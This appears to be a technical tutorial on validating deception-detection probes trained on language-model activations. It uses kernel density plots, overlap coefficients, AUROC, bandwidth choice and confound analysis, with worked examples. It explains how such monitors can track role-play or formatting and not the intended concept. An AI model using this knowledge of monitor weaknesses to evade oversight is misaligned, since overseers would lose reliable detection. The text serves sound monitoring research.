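# Kernel density estimates of probe outputs as a validity check for classifiers trained on model activations

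## What does a probe output, and what might it be reading?

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a neural network's internal activations to detect some property of a text, such as its sentiment or whether it is deceptive. The network stays fixed during this training. Researchers use probes to study what a network's activations hold, and some propose them as monitors for deployed language models because they need little compute. To check a probe, researchers can plot its outputs for the two labelled classes as smooth curves, called kernel density estimates (KDEs), and treat a small overlap as evidence that the probe has learned the intended distinction. How strong that evidence is depends on what a probe's output is and what else could produce the same output.

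### From a text to a number

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the term "probe" for the linear classifiers they fitted separately to each layer of an image-recognition network. They compared probes to thermometers, which take readings at many places without disturbing what they measure.

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and each of its layers computes a vector of numbers for each token. The vector for a given input, layer and position is called an activation. Researchers choose which layer and position to probe. *What are They Thinking?* (Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues, 2026) probed models including Llama-3-8B, which has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation. It tried both the last token's vector and the average over all tokens. In deception detection, *Position* (Gupta,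 Nutter and colleagues, 2026) notes that averaging can obscure a short deceptive passage surrounded by honest text.

A linear probe has one weight for each number in the activation, plus a constant. Writing h for the activation, w for the weights and b for the constant, the probe computes

z = w·h + b

where w·h means "multiply each number in h by its weight and add up the products". The result z is the logit, the probe's raw score.

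Suppose an invented network has activations of only three numbers, and a deception probe has w = (0.8, −0.4, 1.0) and b = −1.5. For the text "The Moon landing was filmed in a studio", the network computes h = (2.0, −1.0, 0.5) at the chosen layer and position. Multiplying each entry of w by the matching entry of h gives 1.6, 0.4 and 0.5, which sum to 2.5, and adding b gives a logit of 1.0. A second text, "Astronauts landed on the Moon in 1969", produces h = (0.5, 1.0, −0.5) and a logit of −2.0.

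The probe converts a logit into a probability with the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A logit of 0 becomes 0.5, the logit of 1.0 becomes 0.73 and the logit of −2.0 becomes 0.12. Calling everything above 0.5 "deceptive" is therefore the same as calling every positive logit "deceptive". The 0.73 is the probe's estimate of the probability that this example belongs with the training examples that somebody labelled deceptive, which is a narrower claim than a 0.73 probability that the text is a lie.

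The preference for a simple weighted sum fits the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. Under this hypothesis, w specifies a direction and the logit measures how far along it an activation lies. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, argue that claims that a feature is represented linearly are well defined only for a particular model, layer, dataset and definition of the feature. They cite work on a network trained on the board game Othello, in which changing only the label definition, from black against white pieces to "my piece" against "your piece", raised the accuracy of linear probes from 62–75% to 99%.

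### Training and scoring

Two ways of finding w are common. One is logistic regression, which searches for the w and b that make the labels most probable. It assigns a loss of −ln(p) to each positive example and −ln(1 − p) to each negative example, where p is the sigmoid output, and minimises the average loss. If the first Moon text is labelled "deceptive" and the second "honest", the losses are 0.31 and 0.13. As Alain and Bengio point out, the search cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is not the global one. Most users also add a penalty on large weights, because the weights would otherwise grow without limit when a flat boundary separates the classes perfectly.

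The difference-of-means method computes w without a search, by subtracting the average activation of one class from that of the other. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) contrasts this method, which depends only on the class centres, with logistic regression, which fits a classification objective across all the training activations. The two methods can therefore give different directions from the same data. A difference-of-means score also has an arbitrary scale, so applying a sigmoid to it does not give a fitted probability.

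Good performance on the training examples means little with either method. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a flat boundary can separate up to 4,097 points in general position under any labelling, including a random one. Researchers therefore score probes on held-out data, meaning labelled examples that they used neither to train the probe nor to choose its layer and settings. Abdelwahab and colleagues used 70% of their examples for training, 10% for validation (choosing settings) and 20% for the final test. They acknowledge that all three portions came from the same prompted generator, so test accuracy may overstate how well the probe would do on new text. Testing on held-out data shows whether a probe has merely memorised its training examples, but not whether it relies on a pattern that runs through the whole dataset.

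Accuracy and AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) are the usual summaries of held-out performance. Accuracy is the share of examples on the correct side of a cut-off. AUROC, which needs no cut-off, is the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. Suppose a probe gives three deceptive examples logits of 2.2, 1.0 and −0.3, and three honest ones 0.1, −0.8 and −2.0. With the cut-off at zero, the probe gets four of six right, so its accuracy is 67%. The deceptive example has the higher logit in eight of the nine possible pairings (the exception is −0.3 against 0.1), so AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

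Accuracy can change while AUROC stays the same. If we add 3 to every logit, all six examples land on the deceptive side of zero and accuracy falls to 50%, but AUROC is still 0.89 because the order of the examples has not changed. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level, and a value well below 0.5 means that the probe ranks examples backwards. Flipping the sign of the scores changes the AUROC from a to 1 − a, so such a probe still carries information about the label, as Jayabahu (2026) stresses in *The Truth Was Never Gone*.

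### One label, two readings

Suppose a team wants to train a probe to detect deception. For deceptive examples, it instructs a model to play characters, such as a swindler or a conspiracy theorist, and collects the false statements the model writes in those roles. For honest examples, it asks the model factual questions without assigning it a character. Deception is the intended concept, the property the labels are meant to mark. Role-play is a confound, another property that correlates with the labels in the data and could be what the probe reads.

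The training procedure cannot distinguish the two readings. Every example labelled 1 for "deceptive" would also be labelled 1 for "role-play", so a probe trained on either label minimises the same function and ends up with the same w and b, and therefore the same logit for every future input. Jayabahu calls this complete agreement between two labels on the training data "perfect aliasing". The labels also agree on held-out examples from the same recipe, so those examples cannot distinguish the readings either. The two readings predict different scores only on other material, such as a model that lies without playing a role, or a fictional character who tells the truth. Which reading fits better there has to be tested, and Jayabahu's experiments include probes that fit each one.

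In some real datasets, the prompt alone predicts whether an answer is true. For *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 responses from three language models, asking each question once under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant" and once under a persona prompt such as "You are a staunch conspiracy theorist". Asked whether a film crew staged the 1969 Moon landing, the models denied it under the assistant prompt and affirmed it under the conspiracy theorist prompt. Because the prompt predicts the truth label perfectly in this dataset, as they acknowledge, they built a second version in which true and false answers both follow the persona prompt. They also report that several earlier lie-detection probes were trained on data with the same defect.

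Besides role-play, Gupta and colleagues list high-stakes vocabulary, villainous personas and negative sentiment as cues that a deception probe might respond to. Confounds can also be more mundane. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026), a probe's accuracy fell from 100% to chance once the analysis removed question source, number of answer options and response length.

Role-play may not count as deception at all. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) compares a role-playing model to an actor or a novelist, who knowingly says false things to an audience that knows they are fiction. If the comparison holds, the imagined team has no confirmed deception in its data, and its problem is more that the label is wrong than that it is confounded. Von Klinski and colleagues stipulate that a statement is a lie if it contradicts what the default assistant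 consistently says when it has no incentive to lie. Other definitions are defensible, but the team has to choose one before anyone can test whether the score tracks deception.

### Three claims about a probe

"The probe detects deception" can mean any of three things:

1. A classifier can predict the labels from the activations.
2. The probe's score tracks the intended concept and not a confound.
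3. The network itself uses what the probe reads.

Held-out accuracy and AUROC are direct evidence that the labels are predictable, but much weaker evidence about what the score tracks. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) illustrates this with two probes. Let T be 1 when the intended concept is present and 0 when it is absent, and let N indicate a confound in the same way. One probe outputs T and the other outputs T + 0.5N. The second probe gives positives a score of 1 or 1.5 and negatives a score of 0 or 0.5, so every positive outranks every negative. Both probes therefore have an AUROC of exactly 1, even though the second probe's score changes by 0.5 when only the confound changes.

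The density plot uses only the probe's scores and the labels, which are also the inputs to AUROC, so a small overlap between the two curves doesn't by itself show that the probe learned the intended distinction.

A probe's success doesn't show that the network uses the information the probe reads. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, explains that researchers train the probe after the network is finished, and nothing ties the probe's success to the network's own predictions. Testing whether the network uses the information requires an intervention. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, ran this kind of test for a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, with the model instructed to answer falsely. They used a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions ("features") from a set of 16,384. They ranked the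 features by how closely each aligned with the probe's weights, and separately by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to each. The top 200 features in each ranking had only 22 in common. Removing features that appeared on both lists flipped the model's answer on 13 to 27% of statements, depending on how many they removed. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped about 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%.

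Evidence that a model uses a probe's direction does not establish what the probe's score tracks. A probe trained to detect deception might have found a direction for role-play, which might well influence what the model writes. If removing that direction changed the model's answers, that would show that the model uses it, but not whether the probe detects deception.

Psychologists study the tracking problem under the name construct validity. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, describe construct validation as defending the interpretation of a test score as a measure of some attribute when no single criterion fully defines that attribute. In their example, a test correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety or academic aspiration. Further studies would support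 the anxiety interpretation if the score were nearly unrelated to things that should go with aspiration, such as vocational aims. Cronbach and Meehl also accept score differences between groups as evidence, but they expect only a coarse match between score and group. They regard too clean a split as a warning because the scores of real groups should overlap. This warning applies only partly to probes, since a probe's labels are supposed to mark the concept itself and not something loosely related to it.

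Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, added that a test can fail by agreeing too well with measures of something else. In their classic case, the subtests of a social intelligence test correlated with one another at 0.23 to 0.31, and with the matching subtests of a mental-alertness test at 0.31 to 0.48. Discriminant evidence shows that a score is distinct from measures of things it should differ from. For probes, Klein requires that the score not depend on the confound once the intended concept is held fixed. To test this, the imagined team would have to compare deception inside role-play with deception outside it, and do the same for honest answers. Its data contain no deception outside role-play and no honesty within it, so no statistic or plot of those data can make these comparisons.

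## How are the two curves drawn, and how is their overlap computed?

A density plot of probe outputs starts from the logits of held-out examples, separated into the two labelled classes. A kernel density estimate turns each class's logits into a smooth curve that is high where many logits lie close together. The overlap coefficient is the area that lies under both curves at once. It depends on how much the researcher smooths the curves, so the same logits can produce noticeably different overlaps.

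### One bump per example

As Chen (2017), in *A Tutorial on Kernel Density Estimation and Recent Advances*, explains, the method replaces each data point with a smooth bump and adds up the bumps. With a Gaussian kernel, the usual choice, each bump is a small bell-shaped normal curve centred on one logit. For n logits z₁, …, zₙ, the height of the estimated curve at z is

p(z) = (1/(n·s)) · Σ φ((z − zᵢ)/s), where φ(u) = e^(−u²/2)/√(2π)

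Here s is the bandwidth (often written as h), the standard deviation of each bump. Dividing by n·s gives each bump an area of 1/n, so the area under the whole curve is 1.

Suppose a deception probe gives five deceptive examples logits of −0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 and 3.5, and five honest examples logits of −3.5, −2, −1.5, −1 and 0.5. (The second list mirrors the first, which shortens the arithmetic.) Take a bandwidth of 1. At z = 0, the deceptive logits are 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 and 3.5 units away, and φ gives bump heights of 0.352, 0.242, 0.130, 0.054 and 0.001. Their average is 0.156, which is the height of the deceptive curve at that point. The same calculation at other points gives:

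| z | Deceptive curve | Honest curve | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.000 | 0.086 | 0.000 |
| −3 | 0.004 | 0.156 | 0.004 |
| −2 | 0.027 | 0.228 | 0.027 |
| −1 | 0.086 | 0.228 | 0.086 |
| 0 | 0.156 | 0.156 | 0.156 |
| 1 | 0.228 | 0.086 | 0.086 |
| 2 | 0.228 | 0.027 | 0.027 |
| 3 | 0.156 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| 4 | 0.086 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

### From two curves to one number

Eidous and Almasri (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise*, define the overlap coefficient of two densities as the integral of whichever is smaller at each point:

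overlap = ∫ min{p₁(z), p₀(z)} dz

They trace the measure to Weitzman's 1970 work on income distributions. On a grid, the integral is approximately the sum of the smaller curve height at each point, multiplied by the spacing between points. The last column of the table adds up to 0.39, and the spacing is 1, so the overlap is about 0.39. A finer grid gives 0.376.

The full procedure has five steps:

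1. Score held-out examples, not training examples, with the finished probe and keep the logits.
2. Fit one curve to each class.
3. Scale each curve separately so that its area is 1.
4. Evaluate both curves at the same grid of logits, running several bandwidths past the most extreme scores on either side.
5. Take the smaller height at each grid point and integrate.

Plotting software may not follow steps 3 and 4. By default, the Python plotting library seaborn scales the curves by class size so that their areas add up to 1. For the ten logits above, each curve would have an area of 0.5, and the shared area would be 0.188 instead of 0.376. With 900 honest examples and 100 deceptive ones, the shared area could not exceed 0.1, even for a probe that outputs random numbers. By default, seaborn also evaluates each curve on its own grid, so anyone who extracts the two arrays of heights and compares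 them entry by entry would be comparing heights at different logits.

Eidous and Almasri avoid the grid by using the fact that the overlap equals the average, over examples from one class, of the smaller of the two densities at each example divided by that class's own density. They compute this ratio at each data point, average it within each class, and then average the two class means. This method and the grid method estimate the same quantity but can give different answers on a finite sample.

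### Choosing the bandwidth

A small bandwidth s produces a wiggly curve that follows individual examples, and a large one flattens real features. Chen describes this trade-off using the curve's average squared error, which has two main parts: error from smoothing, which is proportional to s⁴, and error from sampling noise, which is proportional to 1/(n·s), where n is the number of examples. Their sum is smallest when s is proportional to n^(−1/5), so halving the best bandwidth takes 32 times as much data.

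The constant of proportionality depends on the shape of the true density, which is unknown. Rules of thumb fill the gap by assuming that it is normal. As the lecture notes *Bandwidth selection* show, this assumption turns the general formula into a multiple of the data's standard deviation. For a Gaussian kernel the result is

s = (4/3)^(1/5) · SD · n^(−1/5) ≈ 1.06 · SD · n^(−1/5)

Most software offers variants of this rule under the names Scott and Silverman, two statisticians who wrote textbooks on density estimation. The names don't identify a formula. According to R Documentation's *bandwidth*, the statistical language R replaces the standard deviation with A, the smaller of the standard deviation and the interquartile range (the width of the middle half of the data) divided by 1.34. This protects the rule from outliers. The Python library SciPy, which seaborn uses for its default, multiplies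 the plain standard deviation by a factor that depends only on n. The five deceptive logits have a standard deviation of 1.46 and an interquartile range of 1, and the rules disagree about them by more than a factor of two:

| Rule | Formula | Bandwidth for the five logits |
|---|---|---|
| "Scott" in SciPy | SD · n^(−1/5) | 1.06 |
| "Silverman" in SciPy | 1.06 · SD · n^(−1/5) | 1.12 |
| "Scott" in R Documentation | 1.06 · A · n^(−1/5) | 0.57 |
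| "Silverman" in R Documentation | 0.9 · A · n^(−1/5) | 0.49 |

The two curves for the ten logits overlap by 0.38 with a bandwidth of 1 and by 0.32 with a bandwidth of 0.5. At the smaller bandwidth, the deceptive example at −0.5 and the honest one at 0.5 each form a separate hump, and the curves cross three times instead of once. Five examples per class is an extreme case, and the rules differ less for large, normally distributed samples. But readers cannot tell which bandwidth a paper used if it reports only "Scott's rule".

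SciPy's tutorial *Kernel density estimation* notes that all these rules work best when the data have a single peak, but probe scores may have more than one. If the deceptive class mixes blatant lies with subtle omissions, its logits could well form two clusters, and a bandwidth based on the overall spread would blur them together. seaborn recommends checking the default by increasing and decreasing the smoothing, which takes one extra line of code. The overlap is more believable if it barely changes between half and double the default bandwidth than if it triples.

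### Smoothing pushes the overlap up

Even with a sensible bandwidth, a kernel density estimate is on average wider than the density it estimates. Replacing each logit with a Gaussian bump has the same effect on average as adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation s to it, so the variance of the curve grows by s².

Suppose the true logits of two classes follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1 and means three units apart. The densities cross halfway, 1.5 standard deviations from each mean. A normal distribution has 6.7% of its area beyond that point, so the true overlap is twice that, 0.134. With 100 examples per class, the normal-reference rule gives a bandwidth of 1.06 · 100^(−1/5) = 0.42. The expected curves then have a variance of 1 + 0.42² = 1.18 and a standard deviation of 1.085. They cross 1.5/1.085 = 1.38 standard deviations from each mean, and their overlap is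 0.167, a quarter more than the true value.

The error shrinks slowly as the number of examples grows. With 1,000 examples per class, the bandwidth falls to 0.27 and the shared area to 0.147. The relative error is larger for better-separated classes. If the means are five units apart, the true overlap is 0.012, but with 100 examples per class the expected curves overlap by 0.021.

Chen gives the general formula for this. To a first approximation, the estimated curve is too high by (s²/2)·p″(z), where p″ is the second derivative of the true density. The second derivative is negative near a peak, where the density bends downwards, and positive in the tails, where it bends upwards. When a probe separates the classes well, the overlap consists entirely of tails.

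### Sampling noise pushes it down

Noise has the opposite effect, lowering the estimated overlap, because the overlap uses the smaller curve at every point. Suppose that at some logit both expected curves have a height of 0.10, and each estimated curve is independently equally likely to come out at 0.08 or 0.12. The smaller of the two is 0.12 only when both are high, which happens a quarter of the time, and is otherwise 0.08, so its average is 0.09 rather than 0.10. In general, the expected minimum of two noisy curves is at most the minimum of their expectations. If the two classes have identical distributions, the true overlap is 1, but two finite samples almost never give identical curves, so the estimate comes out below 1.

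Eidous and Almasri tested overlap estimates in simulations with three groups, where the overlap is the area that lies under all three curves. They repeated each setting 1,000 times, and nearly all settings gave estimates that were too low. With 50 observations per group, the estimate averaged 0.782 when the true overlap was 0.916, and 0.057 when it was 0.074. The relative error was largest when the overlap was small. At a true overlap of 0.074, the root-mean-square error was 42% of the true value.

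A two-class density plot may not also understate the overlap. With three noisy curves, one is more likely to be low by chance than with two. Averaging over data points may add to the shortfall, since each example's own bump raises the curve of its own class exactly where the ratio is taken. For two classes on a shared grid, which bias is larger depends on the sample size, the bandwidth and the true overlap. A researcher can find out by running the same code on two samples simulated from known distributions that resemble the real ones.

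The usual bandwidth is also chosen to minimise the error of each curve, not the error of the shared area. Alodat, Alodat and Omari (2020), in *Nonparametric Asymptotic Distributions of Pianka's and MacArthur-Levins Measures*, derived the large-sample behaviour of kernel estimates of two other overlap measures, both based on the product of the densities. Their theorems require a bandwidth that shrinks faster than n^(−1/3), which they note rules out the standard n^(−1/5). The result doesn't carry over directly to the area under the smaller curve, but it is a reason to try less smoothing than the default when the overlap figure matters more than the look of the plot.

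Instead of using kernel density estimates, Eidous and Alsheyyab (2026), in *A Simpson–Based Estimation Approach for the Overlapping Coefficient*, fit a normal distribution to each group from its mean and variance. They then integrate the smaller of the two densities with Simpson's rule, a standard formula for numerical integration. This method has no bandwidth and so no smoothing bias, but it assumes that each class's logits are normally distributed, so it will be wrong if one class is skewed or has two clusters.

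### Why logits are safer than probabilities

Researchers can plot either logits or probabilities. Because the sigmoid is invertible, the true overlap is the same on both scales, but the estimated overlap differs.

The sigmoid squeezes large logits together. Logits of 4 and 8 become probabilities of 0.982 and 0.9997, so most of a confident probe's scores lie close to 0 or 1. A Gaussian bump can extend past these limits. With a bandwidth of 0.05, a bump centred on 0.9997 has almost half its area above 1, where no probability can lie. Clipping the plot at 1 hides the excess but leaves a curve with a total area of less than 1. The seaborn documentation warns about curves that extend past natural limits and suggests a different kind of plot when many observations lie near a limit. The case study *KDE demo* notes that bounded data, or data with many identical values, can produce a misleading curve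 that doesn't immediately look wrong. According to Chen, the smoothing error where a density stops abruptly is proportional to the bandwidth s instead of the much smaller s².

A constant bandwidth in probability also spans more logits near 0 and 1 than near 0.5. A step of 0.05 in probability corresponds to about 0.2 logits near 0.5 and about 2.8 near 0.98. The curve is therefore sharp in the middle but heavily blurred at the ends, where a good probe puts most of its examples.

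Corrections exist, such as reflecting the spilled area back inside the limit, but plotting logits avoids the problem. If a monitor raises an alarm at a probability of 0.99, the researcher can mark the matching logit, 4.6, on the axis. Shifting or rescaling all the scores doesn't change the overlap, provided the bandwidth scales with them, so a difference-of-means score works just as well. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* takes this approach with its logistic regression probe, plotting the distributions of the activations' raw projections onto the probe's direction. It measures separation with d′, the gap between the class means divided by the classes' common standard deviation, rather than an overlap area.

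### Scores for tokens and scores for responses

A probe can score each token or give one score for the whole text. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), which studies whether models internally distinguish tests from real use, uses one score per prompt, read at the last token, from 100 test prompts in each class. Abdelwahab and colleagues instead drew density curves of the probability at every word, pooled over 50 short stories for each concept. They compared the curves with the 0.5 cut-off but did not give a number for the overlap.

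Plotting one score per token or one average score per response can change the overlap a lot. Suppose the average logit of a deceptive response varies around 1 and that of an honest response around −1, both with a standard deviation of 0.5. Within a response, tokens vary independently around the response's average with a standard deviation of 1. If all these distributions are normal, the token scores of each class have a standard deviation of 1.12, and the two classes overlap by 0.37. Averaging 100 tokens per response removes nearly all of the variation between tokens, which reduces the standard deviation to 0.51 and the overlap to 0.05. Both overlap figures are correct for the same probe on the same texts. The token figure suits a monitor that flags single tokens, and the response figure suits one that scores whole responses.

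Pooling tokens has two further drawbacks. Long responses dominate the curves, since a 500-token response contributes ten times as many bumps as a 50-token one. Tokens from the same response also tend to have similar scores, so they provide less information than the same number of independent tokens. In the example above, the scores of two tokens from the same response have a correlation of 0.2. Fifty responses of 100 tokens each provide 5,000 scores, but for estimating the class average these are equivalent to only about 5,000/(1 + 99 · 0.2) ≈ 240 independent scores. A rule of thumb that counts 5,000 data points sets the bandwidth at roughly half of what it would be for 240. The quirks of a few responses can then appear as humps in the curve, which a reader may mistake for structure in the class.

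### How uncertain is the figure?

Small overlaps are estimated from very few examples. With normal classes three units apart and 100 examples in each, about seven examples per class fall on the wrong side of the crossing point. With a gap of five units, the expected number falls to 0.6. An overlap of 0.02 from such a sample comes mostly from the tails of the Gaussian bumps, with one or two examples or none on the wrong side, because the estimated curve beyond the last data point consists only of those tails.

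When the classes differ in size, the smaller one's curve is less reliable. With 1,000 honest and 50 deceptive examples of equal spread, the deceptive curve gets a bandwidth almost twice as large, so smoothing inflates its tail more. Adding more honest examples does not correct this.

The bootstrap is a general method for putting an interval around the overlap estimate. The researcher draws a new sample at random from the existing one, allowing repeats, and recomputes the overlap. After 1,000 or more repetitions, the interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. Chen describes a version that draws individual data points and assumes they are independent. Token scores are not independent, so this version would give an interval that is far too narrow. To correct this, the researcher can instead draw whole responses within each class and keep all the tokens of every response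 drawn. If each question appears in both classes, as in von Klinski and colleagues' lie-detection data, drawing whole questions keeps the paired answers together. The researcher should also recompute the bandwidth in each repetition, because it too depends on the sample.

A bootstrap interval measures noise but does not correct for smoothing bias. Chen warns that intervals which ignore this bias may contain the true density much less often than the nominal 95%, and the same problem affects an overlap computed from the curves. The interval is also computed for one fixed probe, so measuring how much the overlap would change with a different random split of the training data requires retraining the probe.

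### An estimate without a bandwidth

*A novel statistical approach for two-sample testing based on the overlap coefficient* (Komaba, Johno and Nakamoto, 2022) estimates the overlap from the empirical distribution function of each class, which gives the share of that class's scores at or below any value. This method doesn't require drawing any curves.

The simplest version places a single cut on the logit axis, takes the smaller of the two classes' shares on each side, and adds them. It uses the cut that minimizes this sum. For the ten logits above, a cut at −0.7 leaves four of the five honest examples and none of the deceptive ones on the left, so the smaller share there is 0. The right side has one honest example and all five deceptive ones, so the smaller share there is 0.2. No other cut gives a smaller sum, so the estimate is 0.2, compared with 0.38 and 0.32 from the kernel curves. Komaba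 and colleagues prove that the one-cut estimate always equals 1 minus the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest vertical gap between the two empirical distribution functions, so any statistics package can compute it.

One cut is right when the true densities cross once, as two normal densities with equal variances do. Normal densities with different variances usually cross twice, and one cut then overestimates their overlap however large the sample is. Komaba and colleagues show that the estimate converges to the true overlap if the number of cuts matches the number of crossings. In small samples, extra cuts can make the estimate too low. For example, three cuts can divide the ten logits into four groups that each contain only one class, which gives an estimate of 0. The method therefore requires choosing the number of cuts instead of a bandwidth, although one or two cuts are enough for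 most pairs of single-peaked curves. It also tends to underestimate the overlap because it selects the cut that gives the smallest value.

The one-cut overlap can also be used to test whether both classes have the same distribution. If they do, every ordering of the labels along the axis is equally likely, and the p-value is the share of orderings with an overlap at least as small as the observed one. With five examples per class, there are 252 possible orderings, and 20 of them have an overlap of 0.2 or less. An observed overlap of 0.2 therefore has a p-value of 0.08, which is not significant at the usual 5% level even though the classes look clearly separated. The test requires independent observations, so each response can contribute only one score.

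For probes, the test is less useful than the estimate. In simulations by Komaba and colleagues, the two-cut version detected differences more often than five rival tests when two distributions had the same mean and variance but different shapes. When two normal distributions differed only in their means, it ranked fifth of the six, and the t-test for unequal variances ranked first. A working probe's outputs normally differ in mean between the two classes. With enough examples, any of these tests will reject the hypothesis of no difference even for a probe that barely beats chance, so a tiny p-value does not show that the overlap is small.

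### What to report beside an overlap figure

- **Score:** whether it is a logit, a raw projection or a probability, and from which layer and position it comes.
- **Unit:** whether each data point is a token or a response, and how the researcher combined tokens into a response score.
- **Sample:** the number of responses in each class, plus the number of tokens if they are the unit, and confirmation that the examples are held out.
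- **Bandwidth:** its numerical value for each class, since the name of a rule is ambiguous, and the overlap at half and double that value.
- **Integration:** the area of each curve before taking the minimum, and the range and spacing of the shared grid.
- **Uncertainty:** a bootstrap interval, with a statement of what the researcher resampled.
- **Bandwidth-free estimate:** its value and the number of cuts.
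- **Raw scores:** a histogram or a row of tick marks under the curves, so that readers can see how many examples lie where the curves overlap.

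## What does the overlap say about the classifier?

If the two classes are equally common, half the overlap coefficient is the lowest error rate that any classifier can reach using only the probe's score. This holds for the true overlap, but not necessarily for an estimate from a sample.

### Overlap and total variation distance

Let f be the density of the deceptive class's logits and g the density of the honest class's. The overlap is ∫ min{f(z), g(z)} dz. It is closely related to the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of logits. The difference is largest for the set A of all logits where f is higher than g, because adding other logits to A would add at least as much honest probability as deceptive, and removing logits from A would remove more deceptive probability than honest. The distance is therefore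 F(A) − G(A), where F(A) and G(A) are the shares of the deceptive and honest classes with logits in A.

The smaller curve is g inside A and f outside it, so

overlap = G(A) + (1 − F(A)) = 1 − (F(A) − G(A)) = 1 − total variation distance

The earlier example had two normal classes three standard deviations apart. If their means are −1.5 (honest) and 1.5 (deceptive), A is the set of positive logits. It contains 93.3% of deceptive examples and 6.7% of honest ones, so the distance is 0.933 − 0.067 = 0.866, which equals 1 minus the overlap of 0.134.

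### The lowest possible error

Suppose that half of all responses are deceptive and that a classifier sees only the logit. If it answers "deceptive" at logit z, it is wrong about the honest examples there, which add g(z)/2 to its error rate. If it answers "honest", it adds f(z)/2. The best classifier always takes the smaller of the two, so its total error is

lowest error = ½ ∫ min{f(z), g(z)} dz = overlap/2

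*Token-based Decision Criteria Are Suboptimal in In-context Learning* (2024) proves this bound and applies it to kernel density estimates. With an overlap of 0.134, no rule based on the logit can have an error rate below 6.7%.

The probe may do much worse than this bound if its cut-off is in the wrong place. Adding 3 to every logit changes neither the overlap nor AUROC, but it raises the error rate from 6.7% to 46.7% if the cut-off stays at zero. The bound also applies only to this score, and a probe with different weights might separate the classes better using the same activations.

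The overlap between kernel curves only estimates the lower bound on the error rate. For the ten logits in the earlier worked example, the kernel overlap of 0.38 implies an error rate of at least 19%, but a cut-off at −0.7 misclassifies only one of the ten, or 10%. The two rates differ because the kernel smooths the data and because the cut-off was chosen as the best for those same ten points.

### When one class is rare

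If a share π of responses is deceptive, the same argument gives

lowest error = ∫ min{π·f(z), (1 − π)·g(z)} dz

The overlap alone does not determine the lowest achievable error rate, which depends on the class proportion π and the shapes of the curves. That error rate cannot exceed the share of the rarer class, because a classifier that always predicts the more common class is wrong only on the rarer one.

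Suppose that 1% of responses are deceptive and that the class means are two standard deviations apart, at −1 and 1. The overlap is 0.317, so the lowest possible error would be 15.9% if the classes were equally common. With only 1% deceptive, the lowest possible error is 0.95%, barely below the 1% from calling every response honest. To reach it, the classifier has to raise its cut-off from 0 to 2.3, where it misses 90% of the deceptive responses. With the cut-off left at 0, it catches 84% of them, but only about one in 20 of the responses it flags is deceptive.

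Few people would want the monitor with the lowest error rate, since a missed deception usually matters more than a false alarm. To choose the best cut-off, we multiply how common each class is by how bad it is to misclassify it. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the two weights cancel in this example and the best cut-off returns to 0. The overlap is therefore most informative when this product is about equal for the two classes.

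When each curve has an area of 1, the overlap does not depend on how common the classes are. *Statistical Evaluation of Medical Tests* (2020) counts the same property as an advantage of the ROC curve, which is used to calculate AUROC. This property makes results comparable between datasets, but neither the overlap nor AUROC shows how many false alarms a monitor would raise in use.

### Overlap, d′ and AUROC

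For two normal distributions with the same standard deviation, d′ determines both the overlap and AUROC. The overlap consists of the two tails beyond the midpoint, which is d′/2 standard deviations from each mean. This gives the formula in Alcaraz-Peñalba, Franco-Pereira and Pardo (2026), *Generalized confidence intervals for the covariate-specific overlap coefficient*:

overlap = 2Φ(−d′/2)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. For AUROC, subtract a random honest logit from a random deceptive one. The difference is normal, with a mean of d′ and a standard deviation of √2 when the unit is the classes' common standard deviation. The probability that it is positive is

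AUROC = Φ(d′/√2)

| d′ | Overlap | Best accuracy, equal classes | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 50.0% | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.617 | 69.1% | 0.760 |
| 2 | 0.317 | 84.1% | 0.921 |
| 3 | 0.134 | 93.3% | 0.983 |
| 4 | 0.046 | 97.7% | 0.998 |
| 5 | 0.012 | 99.4% | 0.9998 |
| 6 | 0.003 | 99.9% | 0.99999 |

AUROC is higher than the best accuracy in every row but the first. Parodi, Verda and colleagues (2022) show in *The clinical meaning of the area under a receiver operating characteristic curve* that, for balanced groups, AUROC is an upward-biased measure of the best achievable accuracy. At an AUROC of 0.76, the best cut-off is right 69% of the time, so reading AUROC as accuracy is too optimistic.

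If the curves aren't assumed to be normal, the same overlap is compatible with a range of AUROCs. Suppose a probe gives only two scores, high and low, and 90% of deceptive examples and 10% of honest ones score high. The overlap is 0.2 and AUROC is 0.90 (counting ties as half). A second probe ranks 80% of the deceptive examples above everything else and 80% of the honest ones below everything else, and mixes the remaining fifth of each class at random in the middle. Its overlap is also 0.2, but its AUROC is 0.98, because a deceptive example can score below an honest one only when both are in the middle. These are the lowest and highest AUROCs possible for an overlap of 0.2, provided that a higher logit never makes deception less likely. Under that condition, AUROC always lies between 1 − overlap/2 and 1 − overlap²/2.

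### Scores that need two cut-offs

That proviso can fail. Suppose both classes have a mean logit of 0, but the honest logits have a standard deviation of 1 and the deceptive ones 3. This could happen if one kind of lie scores very high and another very low. By symmetry, a random deceptive example outranks a random honest one exactly half the time, so AUROC is 0.5, which is chance level, even though the overlap is only 0.52.

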